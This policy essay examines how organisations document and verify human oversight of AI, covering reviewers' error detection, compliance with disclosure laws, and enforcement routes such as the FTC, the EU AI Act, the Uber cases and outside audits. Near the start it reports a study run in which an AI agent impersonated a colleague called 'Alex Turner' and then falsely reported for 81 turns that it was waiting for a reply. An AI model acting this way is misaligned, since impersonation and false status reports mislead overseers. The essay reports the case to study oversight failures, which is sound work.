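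Evidence of an error often exists, but not where an overseer would look. Wang and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run, long before anything visibly went wrong. In 72% of the runs, the record already contained evidence that contradicted the error, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who read only the latest status message would have concluded that Alex was slow to answer. Wang and colleagues did not test human supervisors, so their work shows where evidence of an error can be found, but not whether people would use it.

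A developer should therefore document what the overseer sees, which parts of it the AI wrote, and whether the overseer forms an opinion before seeing the AI's, as in the CV-screening record. For an agent, the overseer would also need to see its early actions, not just a summary at the end.

### Feedback

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. They chose better checks and understood the results better, but they did not check more often, and their confidence hardly changed. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement, since one participant said that an unexpected failure had made them look for a trap.

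A visible failure may also make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second group had just six people, so this is only a hint, but it fits the older finding that people relax when a machine is doing well.

Recruiters rarely find out that they wrongly rejected a qualified applicant, because the applicant goes to work somewhere else. A developer should document how overseers find out about the errors they missed and how long that takes. If they would never find out, planting errors can give them feedback as well as measure how often they catch errors.

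### How often errors occur

Errors are far more common in experiments than in most workplaces. Half of the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's study were wrong. At the invented payroll company, about one in 100 of the changes that reach an engineer has a serious defect. If people pay less attention when errors are rare, an engineer who catches 75% of defects in a test may catch a much smaller share in daily work.

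Sorting cases with AI also changes how often reviewers encounter what they are looking for. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that when AI divides scans by risk, some reading lists contain more cancers than usual, and radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag a scan. This affects their hits and false alarms even if their skill stays the same. A developer should state how common errors are among the cases its overseers see and how common they were in the test. If errors were much more common in the test, customers should treat its detection rate as optimistic.

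### Skill

Self-rated beginners in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the medical studies also found that experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Training customers' staff to use an AI product therefore may not make them better at finding its mistakes. A developer should document the professional experience of the people it tested, so that a customer with junior staff knows the result may not apply.

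### Authority

There is least evidence on whether overseers can act on the errors they notice. In most of these experiments, participants could reject any output without a manager objecting. We can therefore infer little from the detection rates about workplaces where overruling the software is slow or unpopular.

People with the formal power to intervene can still find it unpleasant or difficult to do so. One grader in Faas and colleagues' workshops looked for answers the AI had given too many marks, and felt bad about taking marks away from students. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting an agent halfway through a task did not get it back on track, so the only real option was to stop it and start again.

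A developer should document who can overrule the system, whether they need permission, how much work overruling it creates for them, and how often they have done it. The developer can then compare these records with how many planted errors reviewers catch in tests. If a customer's recruiters find 12 of 20 planted errors in a test but have not overturned any rejections in a year of real work, more training in spotting errors is unlikely to help. The customer should find out what happens to recruiters who disagree with the software.

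## Whether organisations comply with disclosure rules

Reviewers often miss errors without knowing it, so a developer has to collect evidence of how well they work before it can describe their performance honestly. Whether a legal duty to document oversight would produce an honest description is a separate question. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems haven't begun, so the best evidence on that question comes from other disclosure rules, mainly those for hiring software in New York City, government algorithms in the UK and Canada, and the largest AI developers.

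A disclosure rule can fail because an organisation publishes nothing, publishes late, or publishes something false or too vague to use. Most compliance figures count only missing documents, and in New York it proved impossible to count even those properly.

### Missing documents

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts job applicants. An employer that uses it must hire an independent auditor every year to compare outcomes by sex and race. The employer must also post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the software. In the CV-screening example, 24% of men and 16% of women go forward, so the auditor would report an "impact ratio" of 0.67 for women (16 divided by 24). US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the law sets no minimum.

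In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

No audit was found for about 95% of employers, but nobody can tell how many of them broke the law. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets any of these conditions. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't distinguish an employer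 that is breaking the law from one that is exempt.

This loophole lets an employer avoid the audit by claiming human oversight. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several is exempt, even if the recruiters follow the score every time. Some employers posted statements that they did not rely solely on such software, which is not enough to exempt them. Many may have been sincere, like the UK employers who told the ICO that their software only supported human decisions.

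The UK government gave its own departments less room to exempt themselves. Central government departments must use its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which consists of a fixed template and a public repository. They had until the end of 2025 to publish a record for every tool that officials had identified as in scope by March. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that they met this target and that the repository held 125 records in 2026. The target excluded the public bodies attached to departments, and departments could meet it without recording tools that nobody had identified. New York City's government has the same weakness. State auditors found that it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

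Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess the impact of an automated system before putting it into production, and to publish the result. The assessment places the system at one of four impact levels, and that level determines the safeguards it needs, including the degree of human involvement. Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, adding those safeguards does not lower the level. This design is much better than New York's because a department can't reduce its obligations by adding a reviewer who does very little.

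The directive exempts some systems, such as national security systems and, in the Government of Canada (2021) text, those that departments developed or bought before April 2020. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, names several agencies that have completed assessments, including the federal police. But there seems to be no public count of the systems that should have one, so outsiders can't calculate Canada's compliance rate either.

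### Late documents and silent changes

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. The law requires a new audit every year that an employer uses the software, but they found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the software. It is also hard to tell whether the first audits were on time, because 86% of the audits lacked the date the employer began using the software, which the law requires employers to disclose.

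Some employers and auditors overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues could compare the two years only because they had saved copies.

AI developers also change their documents, and SB 53 and the EU code of practice both require them to explain changes to their safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how much a reader would learn from such explanations. It compares successive versions of the frameworks, commitment by commitment, and looks for each change in the developer's own account of the revision.

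The eight revisions that came with an account of what had changed contained 392 material changes. For 30% of these changes, the account did not mention even the general type of commitment. For 64%, a reader could not have learned from the account what had changed and in which direction. That share was 70% for changes that weakened a commitment and 52% for those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, deleted the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that accelerates research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI published no account of the four revisions Zhu traced.

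The unexplained share was 60% in the revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in those after it. Three revisions before and five after are too few to establish the law's effect, but there is no sign of improvement. The figures are also weaker because Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models' coding matched his much more closely on whether an account mentioned a change at all than on whether it described the change fully.

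A supervision record could deteriorate in the same way. A developer that cut the time reviewers spend on each CV from five minutes to two could report that it had "streamlined the review process", and a customer who read only the summary of changes would have no reason to worry.

### Vague documents

California also requires developers to describe their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all complied in the sense that they posted something. Anthropic tried to cover every item on the law's list, while Google posted a brief statement that applies to all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube. Someone who only counted documents would rate both companies as fully compliant.

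Since February 2025, Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, many of the statements were hard to find or not very informative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

The UK records go further towards describing oversight. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports that they cover the role of trained staff wherever civil servants use algorithms to make quicker decisions. But an entry such as "a trained caseworker reviews every recommendation" does not show whether the caseworker has 20 seconds or 20 minutes for each case.

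Some researchers therefore score what documents contain. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, checked 39 language models against 21 documentation criteria based on the AI Act. The average score was 64%, and the highest was 90%, for a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind. Disclosure is worse for changes made after a model is on the market, on which the nine companies in *Silent Updates* (2026) averaged 44%.

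The broadest of these exercises is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of this fall is probably due to changes in the index, which covered a different set of companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), applied stricter criteria for several indicators. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

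IBM scored 95 on the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Since at least one company managed to disclose nearly everything, low scores seem to be mostly a matter of choice. But the index covers matters such as training data and energy use, so even IBM's score doesn't measure how well people oversee its systems.

### False documents

None of the figures so far shows whether a document is true. That can be hard to judge, because a document can be accurate in a narrow sense but still misleading, as many of the New York audits are.

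The law lets an auditor use "test data" when an employer has too little data on real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found audits based on scores from a random number generator and on test data in which every group had exactly the same success rate. Even if the arithmetic is correct, such results don't show how the software treats applicants. An employer can also post an audit that pools data from many companies, even if little or none of that data is its own.

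Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of all the audits in the sample, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group in question. This is an extreme assumption, but 28% could still fall below 0.8 if the unidentified applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else. One vendor nonetheless announced that its audit had ensured its screening was not "influenced by any biases".

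Accurate documents can also mislead if organisations withhold the unfavourable ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Clients have a reason to withhold a bad audit, because a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in court.

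The city's consumer protection agency is supposed to catch these problems. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit of the agency's work that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The agency had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. A lack of complaints in New York is therefore very poor evidence that employers obey the law.

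The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It will interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software where appropriate, which could reveal false statements that nobody would notice by reading the documents.

| Scheme | Could it detect a missing document? | A late one? | A vague one? | A false one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's hiring law | Rarely, because employers can exempt themselves | Only with saved copies and the date of first use | Yes, by comparing it with the required contents | Not without data on applicants |
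| UK records | Yes, for tools that officials have identified | Yes, where there is a deadline | Yes, because all records use one template | Not without inspecting the work |
| Canadian assessments | Only if outsiders know that the system exists | Yes, if the launch date is known | Partly, by comparing published assessments | Not without inspecting the work |
| AI developers' safety frameworks | Yes, because there are few large developers | Partly, because developers sometimes replace a file without relabelling it | Yes, by comparing versions | Not without access to the company |
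| Transparency index | Yes, because a missing answer earns no point | No, because it sets no legal deadline | Yes, because scorers judge the detail | Rarely, because scorers rely on what companies disclose |

### Whether writing a document changes anything

There is little evidence that these duties have changed AI systems or how people oversee them. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. This is plausible, but one employer's reply is weak evidence, and nobody knows whether its applicants were treated more fairly once people replaced the tools.

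The transparency index offers stronger evidence of a more modest effect. The 2024 edition asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some also set up internal processes to produce it. Specific questions from outsiders can therefore get companies to answer, but the fall in 2025 suggests that they won't necessarily keep doing so.

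Disclosure rules can also discourage organisations from gathering information they would have to disclose. If a developer must publish the detection rate from any test of its overseers, the safest legal course is to run no test. A rule that requires developers both to run the test and to publish the result would avoid this.

None of these studies measured whether reviewers caught more errors after their organisation had documented its oversight. A developer could test this fairly simply by planting errors at 40 customers, having 20 of them complete a supervision record, and then planting errors at all 40 again. Without such a result, the belief that documentation improves oversight depends on small cases, such as the four trials of Gaube and colleagues' template.

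### What goes with better compliance

Some features of these schemes seem to improve compliance, but the schemes differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of a single feature. For instance, UK departments answer to the government that set their deadline, while New York employers worry about lawsuits.

Fixed fields make omissions visible. New York requires the date of first use but prescribes no form, so a disclosure can omit the date without leaving a blank. The EU's template for summaries of training data, which *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes, has separate questions about scraped, user and synthetic data, so a developer can't easily skip one. Itemising changes also seems to help. In the eight revisions Zhu studied, developers that listed more separate changes tended to leave fewer unexplained, while the length of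 the account mattered less. He also traced one revision for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing all five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries did not fully explain two of them.

A public register makes disclosures much easier to find. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits on employers' websites, while anyone can look up a UK record in one place. If the register keeps old versions, organisations can't erase last year's report by posting a new one.

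Sending the document to a particular office also helps. New York employers post their audits on their own websites and don't have to send them to the city. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit each audit to the agency that enforces the law. The EU's AI Office already receives updated frameworks from companies that follow the code of practice, so it could repeat Zhu's comparison at any time.

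Most importantly, the organisation should not be able to decide that the rule doesn't apply to it. Wright and colleagues would cover any software that gives job seekers a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. For human oversight, a regulator could go further and require a record from any developer that tells customers that people oversee its system. The developer could hardly argue that the rule did not apply while the claim was still on its website.

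## Who should check the documents and penalise false claims

If the law required a record from every developer that claims human oversight, someone would still have to identify the false records. New York City's agency relied on reading employers' audits and missed most of the potential problems that state auditors later found in them. Whoever checks a claim usually needs to see the logs, and the penalty for a false claim has to cost the developer more than making a true one would have. Several kinds of organisation could do part of this work.

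| Route | Who acts | What starts it | What they must show | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deception law | The Federal Trade Commission | A complaint or the agency's own enquiries | The company had no reasonable basis for the claim, or the claim misled customers about something that mattered to them | An order to stop, sometimes with refunds |
| US securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission, or shareholders | A misleading statement to investors | The statement was false and important and, for most fraud claims, the company knew or was reckless | Penalties or damages |
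| EU AI Act | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | A complaint, an incident or an inspection | The company broke one of its duties or misled the authority | Fines, corrections, withdrawal from the market |
| EU data protection law | The person affected, or a data protection authority | An automated decision with serious effects | No person genuinely took part in the decision | Disclosure, court penalties, fines |
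| Negligence and product liability | The person harmed | An injury or loss | Carelessness or a defective product caused the harm | Damages |
| Contract | The customer | A broken promise | The system or the oversight fell short of the contract | Refund, damages, an end to the contract |
| Outside review | A reviewer the developer hires | An agreement or a fixed schedule | The developer's practice differs from its documents | Usually only a report |

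### A reasonable basis for the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, already applies a rule that suits oversight claims. Its policy on advertising substantiation requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim, express or implied, before making it, so a test run after the FTC inquires comes too late. The FTC can ask what evidence a developer had when it published the claim, without having to prove that the developer's reviewers missed anything.

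The FTC expects a company to have the kind of evidence its advertisement implies, so a company that says "tests show that our reviewers catch 95% of errors" must have tests that show this. For claims that don't mention any evidence, ANA (2024), the US advertisers' association, lists six factors that determine how much is needed: the type of product, the type of claim, the benefit to consumers if the claim is true, how easily the company could get evidence, the consequences if the claim is false, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. The last factor is usually the most important.

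Most of these factors favour testing the overseers. For the CV-screening software, a small test would take only a few hours, and a false claim can make people miss out on jobs. The expert factor is less clear. No agreed standard for testing overseers exists yet, so a developer could argue that experts don't expect such tests, but that argument is weak now that several experiments have found that reviewers often miss errors.

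Implied claims matter because developers rarely publish a detection rate. "A recruiter reviews every rejection" describes only what recruiters do, but an employer could reasonably take it to mean that they catch most of the mistakes. Under the FTC's policy on deception, omitting important information can also make a claim misleading. The agency can sometimes presume what customers would believe, but in other cases it needs evidence. A developer that knew its recruiters caught only 35% of wrongful rejections, and advertised the review without the figure, would be taking a serious legal risk.

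Vague slogans are much harder to penalise, because a developer can defend "humans stay in control" as a general sentiment that nobody could prove or disprove. This is the rule's main weakness, since it gives a cautious company a reason to publish a slogan instead of a number.

### What happened to companies that overstated their AI

The closest FTC cases concern accuracy and bias. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC found the true figure was 53%, according to the law firm Benesch. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* explains that Workado had trained the tool almost entirely on academic writing and then sold it for general use. A developer would make a similar mistake if it tested human oversight of its system with experienced recruiters and then advertised the result to employers whose recruiters are junior. The FTC's list of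 cases also includes IntelliVision, which claimed its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias.

The penalties are often small. Workado paid nothing, but it had to stop making accuracy claims without competent evidence, tell its customers about the order, and accept monitoring. Air AI, which the FTC accused of misleading small businesses about earnings and refunds, agreed to an $18 million judgment, but its operators will pay $50,000. CFO Dive reports that most of the judgment was suspended because the company and its operators couldn't pay.

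The FTC can also need two rounds of litigation to get money. DLA Piper (2026), discussing an action against the marketing company CMG, describes a route that requires the agency to first win a final order in its own administrative proceeding and then sue in federal court. The CMG action is still encouraging for anyone who wants the FTC to police oversight claims, because it shows that the agency will protect businesses as well as individuals, and most customers who read oversight claims are businesses.

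According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC under the current administration has taken a "dual approach", cutting back enforcement over what AI products can do while still pursuing companies that make false statements about them. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the administration also told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or drop any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC's two commissioners set aside its order against Rytr, whose software could write fake reviews, according to the trade site Everything-PR. That order concerned what Rytr's customers might do with the software. A false oversight claim is a misstatement by the developer, so it falls in the category the FTC still pursues.

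### Statements to investors

Once a developer's shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's have since November 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and shareholders can also sue over a false statement about oversight if it would have mattered to a reasonable investor. For most fraud claims, they must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. This is much harder to prove than the lack of a reasonable basis, which is the FTC's standard.

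The SEC has penalised companies for exaggerating their AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about how they used it. The SEC's January 2025 order against Presto Automation is more relevant to oversight. Presto had said that its voice system for drive-through restaurants removed the need for people to take orders, when people had to help with the vast majority of them. Presto understated human involvement rather than overstating it, as a false oversight claim would, but investigators could use the same kind of logs to check either claim. All three companies settled, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning, and Presto paid no penalty.

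Securities law could also make safety documents less candid. In its risk reports, Anthropic admits mistakes that a cautious lawyer might prefer to leave out, because shareholders could quote them in a lawsuit. Leaving out a known problem is risky too, so companies have an incentive to use wording that commits them to very little.

### Inspectors who can demand the file

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Under Article 74 they can obtain a developer's documentation and the data it used to train and test the system. They can also ask for the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have not been enough. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to these authorities, which can order the company to fix or withdraw a dangerous system.

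Article 99, as adopted in 2024, sets the maximum fines. A company that breaks its duties on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. One that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1%. For small firms, the lower of the two amounts applies.

The smaller fine for misleading an authority creates an incentive to lie. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €2 billion knows that an honest answer would reveal a breach. It could be fined up to €60 million for the breach and another €20 million for lying. If it expected the maximum fines, lying would be cheaper on average as long as the chance of discovery was below 75% (60 divided by 80). This calculation is crude, because real fines depend on the circumstances, including how well the company cooperates,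 but it suggests that authorities should compare the file with the logs instead of relying on fines to deter lying.

The AI Act's rule on misleading information applies only to what developers tell authorities and the bodies that certify products. A false slogan on a website falls under the EU's separate rules on misleading advertising. If the developer repeats the claim in its instructions for use, it also breaches the AI Act's requirement that those instructions be correct.

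These measures don't help much yet. According to a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, most of the penalty rules have applied since August 2025, but the duties on recruiting software don't start until December 2027, so a developer can't yet break them. As of October 2026, the EU had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, and was still preparing the rest.

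The Commission will enforce the Act directly for some AI systems, through its AI Office, and has drafted a procedure for this. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, from November 2026, supports the draft's time limits on bringing cases and its safeguards on access to the case file. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also wants more protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. A company under investigation normally has a right to see the evidence against it, and might easily guess which contractor or customer supplied a set of review logs.

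Authorities will depend on such people because an inspector who reads that "recruiters review proposed rejections" has no particular reason to doubt it. The employer using the system may already have deleted the logs that would contradict it.

### What Uber could not show

A Dutch court has already examined whether a company's human reviewers had any part in its decisions. Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber answered that its software only flagged suspected fraud and that two members of its risk team then decided. Internal protocols required those employees to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

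In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or heard their side. Uber said the team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but according to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, it did not show that this was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account.

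Uber had a protocol telling reviewers what to consider, which is the kind of document a supervision record would contain, but the court wanted to know what the reviewers had done in these particular cases. A developer that expects to defend its oversight claim therefore needs to record details of individual reviews, such as what the reviewer opened, what they concluded and whether they spoke to the person concerned.

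Uber also argued that explaining its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets and help people evade them. The court found that Uber had not justified a complete refusal. Uber then failed to disclose enough about two of the drivers, and another court held that it owed €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day (WageIndicator, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, 2023).

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000, for automated decisions about drivers. The French regulator CNIL worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes no human intervention at all when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or deactivated them for low ratings. The only larger GDPR fine is €1.2 billion against Meta, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Uber is appealing. It says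 that people are involved in these decisions today and that drivers can challenge a deactivation, according to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026).

This route is slow, since the French drivers' complaint dates from 2020. It also applies only to the organisation that makes the decision. Hennis points out that Uber had built its own software, whereas most organisations buy theirs, and that a supplier's compliance documents don't show whether anyone at the customer looked at the output. An employer that trusted a developer's oversight claim would itself have to answer for the decision.

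The Amsterdam test is also fairly easy to pass for a company that does involve people. The court asked whether a human had taken part, not whether that person could spot the software's mistakes, so a company whose interviewers always agreed with the software might have passed.

### Suing after somebody is harmed

A person whom an AI system injures can sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. US courts sometimes define reasonable care with the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss:

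B < P × L

Suppose a better alarm for an insulin pump would cost €50,000 a year and remove a 1% yearly chance of an injury causing €10 million in harm. The expected loss without the alarm is €100,000 a year, which is more than the alarm would cost, so the company should have fitted it.

Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the negligence formula fails for human oversight because nobody knows what value to give B, the burden of taking precautions. If a hospital buys AI that detects tumours doctors can't see, doctors couldn't check its findings however hard they tried. Courts may then rely on hindsight and assume that someone was careless because something went wrong. The overseer can also get the blame. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while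 Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family.

Htin proposes more definite tests for courts. An organisation that uses AI would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without both designing the job around human limits and training that person for the system's failures. If nobody could explain how an AI system caused harm, the court would presume that its developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Texas already protects developers who follow NIST's framework.

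The presumption is a good idea, because the developer has evidence that the victim lacks. The protection for following a standard is more doubtful. A developer could document every step of a risk process and still rely on reviewers who catch almost no errors, so the protection should also depend on a test of the overseers.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive allows a limited form of such a presumption for products sold after 9 December 2026. If a system's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove that it caused the harm, the court can presume that it did once the victim has shown this is likely. A company that refuses to disclose court-ordered evidence also risks a presumption that its product was defective. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it won't help someone who lost a job opportunity.

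If a developer lists "engineers approve in bulk late in the day" as a failure mode and then does nothing about it, its own document can be used to show that it foresaw the harm. This is fair, but it gives developers a reason not to look for failures. Insurers could counter that incentive. Htin suggests that they can charge less for safer practices and spot patterns across many firms' accidents. An insurer could therefore offer a discount to developers who run seeded-error tests.

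Other companies learn little from a lawsuit if the parties settle in secret. Manheim and Homewood argue that reviewing failures is useful partly because it warns other companies, and they see this as a strong reason not to let accidents go undisclosed.

### Conditions of release and purchase

Governments and customers can also demand evidence before a system harms anyone. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials wanted to understand the models' security implications before release. But testing a model can't reveal whether a customer's engineers will approve whatever it writes, so a government that wanted evidence of human oversight would have to ask for it separately.

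A customer can ask for this documentation in the contract. The employer in the CV-screening example could require the developer to guarantee a detection rate under stated conditions, such as five minutes per application, and to provide review logs. It could also reserve the right to plant its own errors and to end the contract with a refund if the results fell too far below the guarantee. The employer would then have to prove only breach of contract, which is far simpler than proving deception or negligence. A public body could have all bidders run the same set of planted applications, then publish the results for smaller buyers to use.

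Small buyers usually have to accept the developer's standard terms. Worse, an employer that bought the software to save time might be content with a review that exists mainly on paper, and the applicants who would object have no say in the contract.

### Auditors whom the developer pays

Developers can also hire outsiders to check them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which it distinguishes from checking whether the framework is good enough. A developer that promised only to "review its processes regularly" could easily pass a compliance review, so the review is useful only if the promises are specific.

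The result also depends on what the reviewer can see. In the least demanding review that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer uses only public documents and organisation charts to examine how the company says it governs itself. The most demanding review adds internal reports, staff interviews and technical evidence such as monitoring systems. A reviewer with only the organisation chart would not discover that recruiters were rushing.

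No existing type of firm is ideal for this job. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the technology, but are small and have not done compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues therefore pair a Big Four firm with AI specialists in their more ambitious versions. (METR is also among the organisations their paper's authors come from.)

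It is hard for a reviewer to stay independent when the developer pays it. Reviewers want to keep their clients, and a small firm may get much of its income from one of them. A reviewer that also sells the developer consulting or model evaluations has even more to lose. Concern for its reputation gives a reviewer a reason to be accurate, but mostly if outsiders can eventually discover that it was wrong. Homewood and colleagues suggest choosing a reviewer that sells the developer nothing else. Regulators could go further and assign the reviewer themselves. They could also require the developer to publish the result whatever it is, since some New York employers paid for audits and then declined to post them.

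Giving reviewers access to documents also carries security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by tracking which files a reviewer opens and by showing the most sensitive ones only in a supervised room.

### The White House accord

Six companies have now promised to hire auditors. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

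- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The third layer goes further than a compliance review, because the auditor has to assess whether the controls work as well as whether the company follows its own rules. But it still mainly covers controls on frontier models inside these companies. An auditor could approve all of those controls without learning anything about the recruiters or engineers who oversee the models' work at a customer's office.

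Under deadlines set later, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for the controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably check. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish. The commitment about the board is weaker still, since each company only "will aim" to have its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

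The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, deception law offers a partial substitute. A company doesn't have to hire an auditor, but if it tells customers that an independent auditor has confirmed its controls, the FTC can ask to see the evidence.

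### Staff who talk to auditors

Employees often know that a document is false before anyone else. Homewood and colleagues list reasons they might not tell a reviewer: fear of retaliation, the wish to protect their pay, doubt that anything would change, and worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. They recommend private interviews, anonymous reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. They also want managers to explain exactly what the confidentiality agreements cover.

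A dispute at OpenAI shows why that last point matters. In October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also fear that how the company communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement.

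The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to control sensitive information, since a leak could expose its security systems or help someone copy its models. But even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be less willing to answer an evaluator's questions, and an auditor hired under the accord will need those answers. Companies could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, what information each employee may share with the reviewer. Someone outside the chain of command could decide unclear cases.

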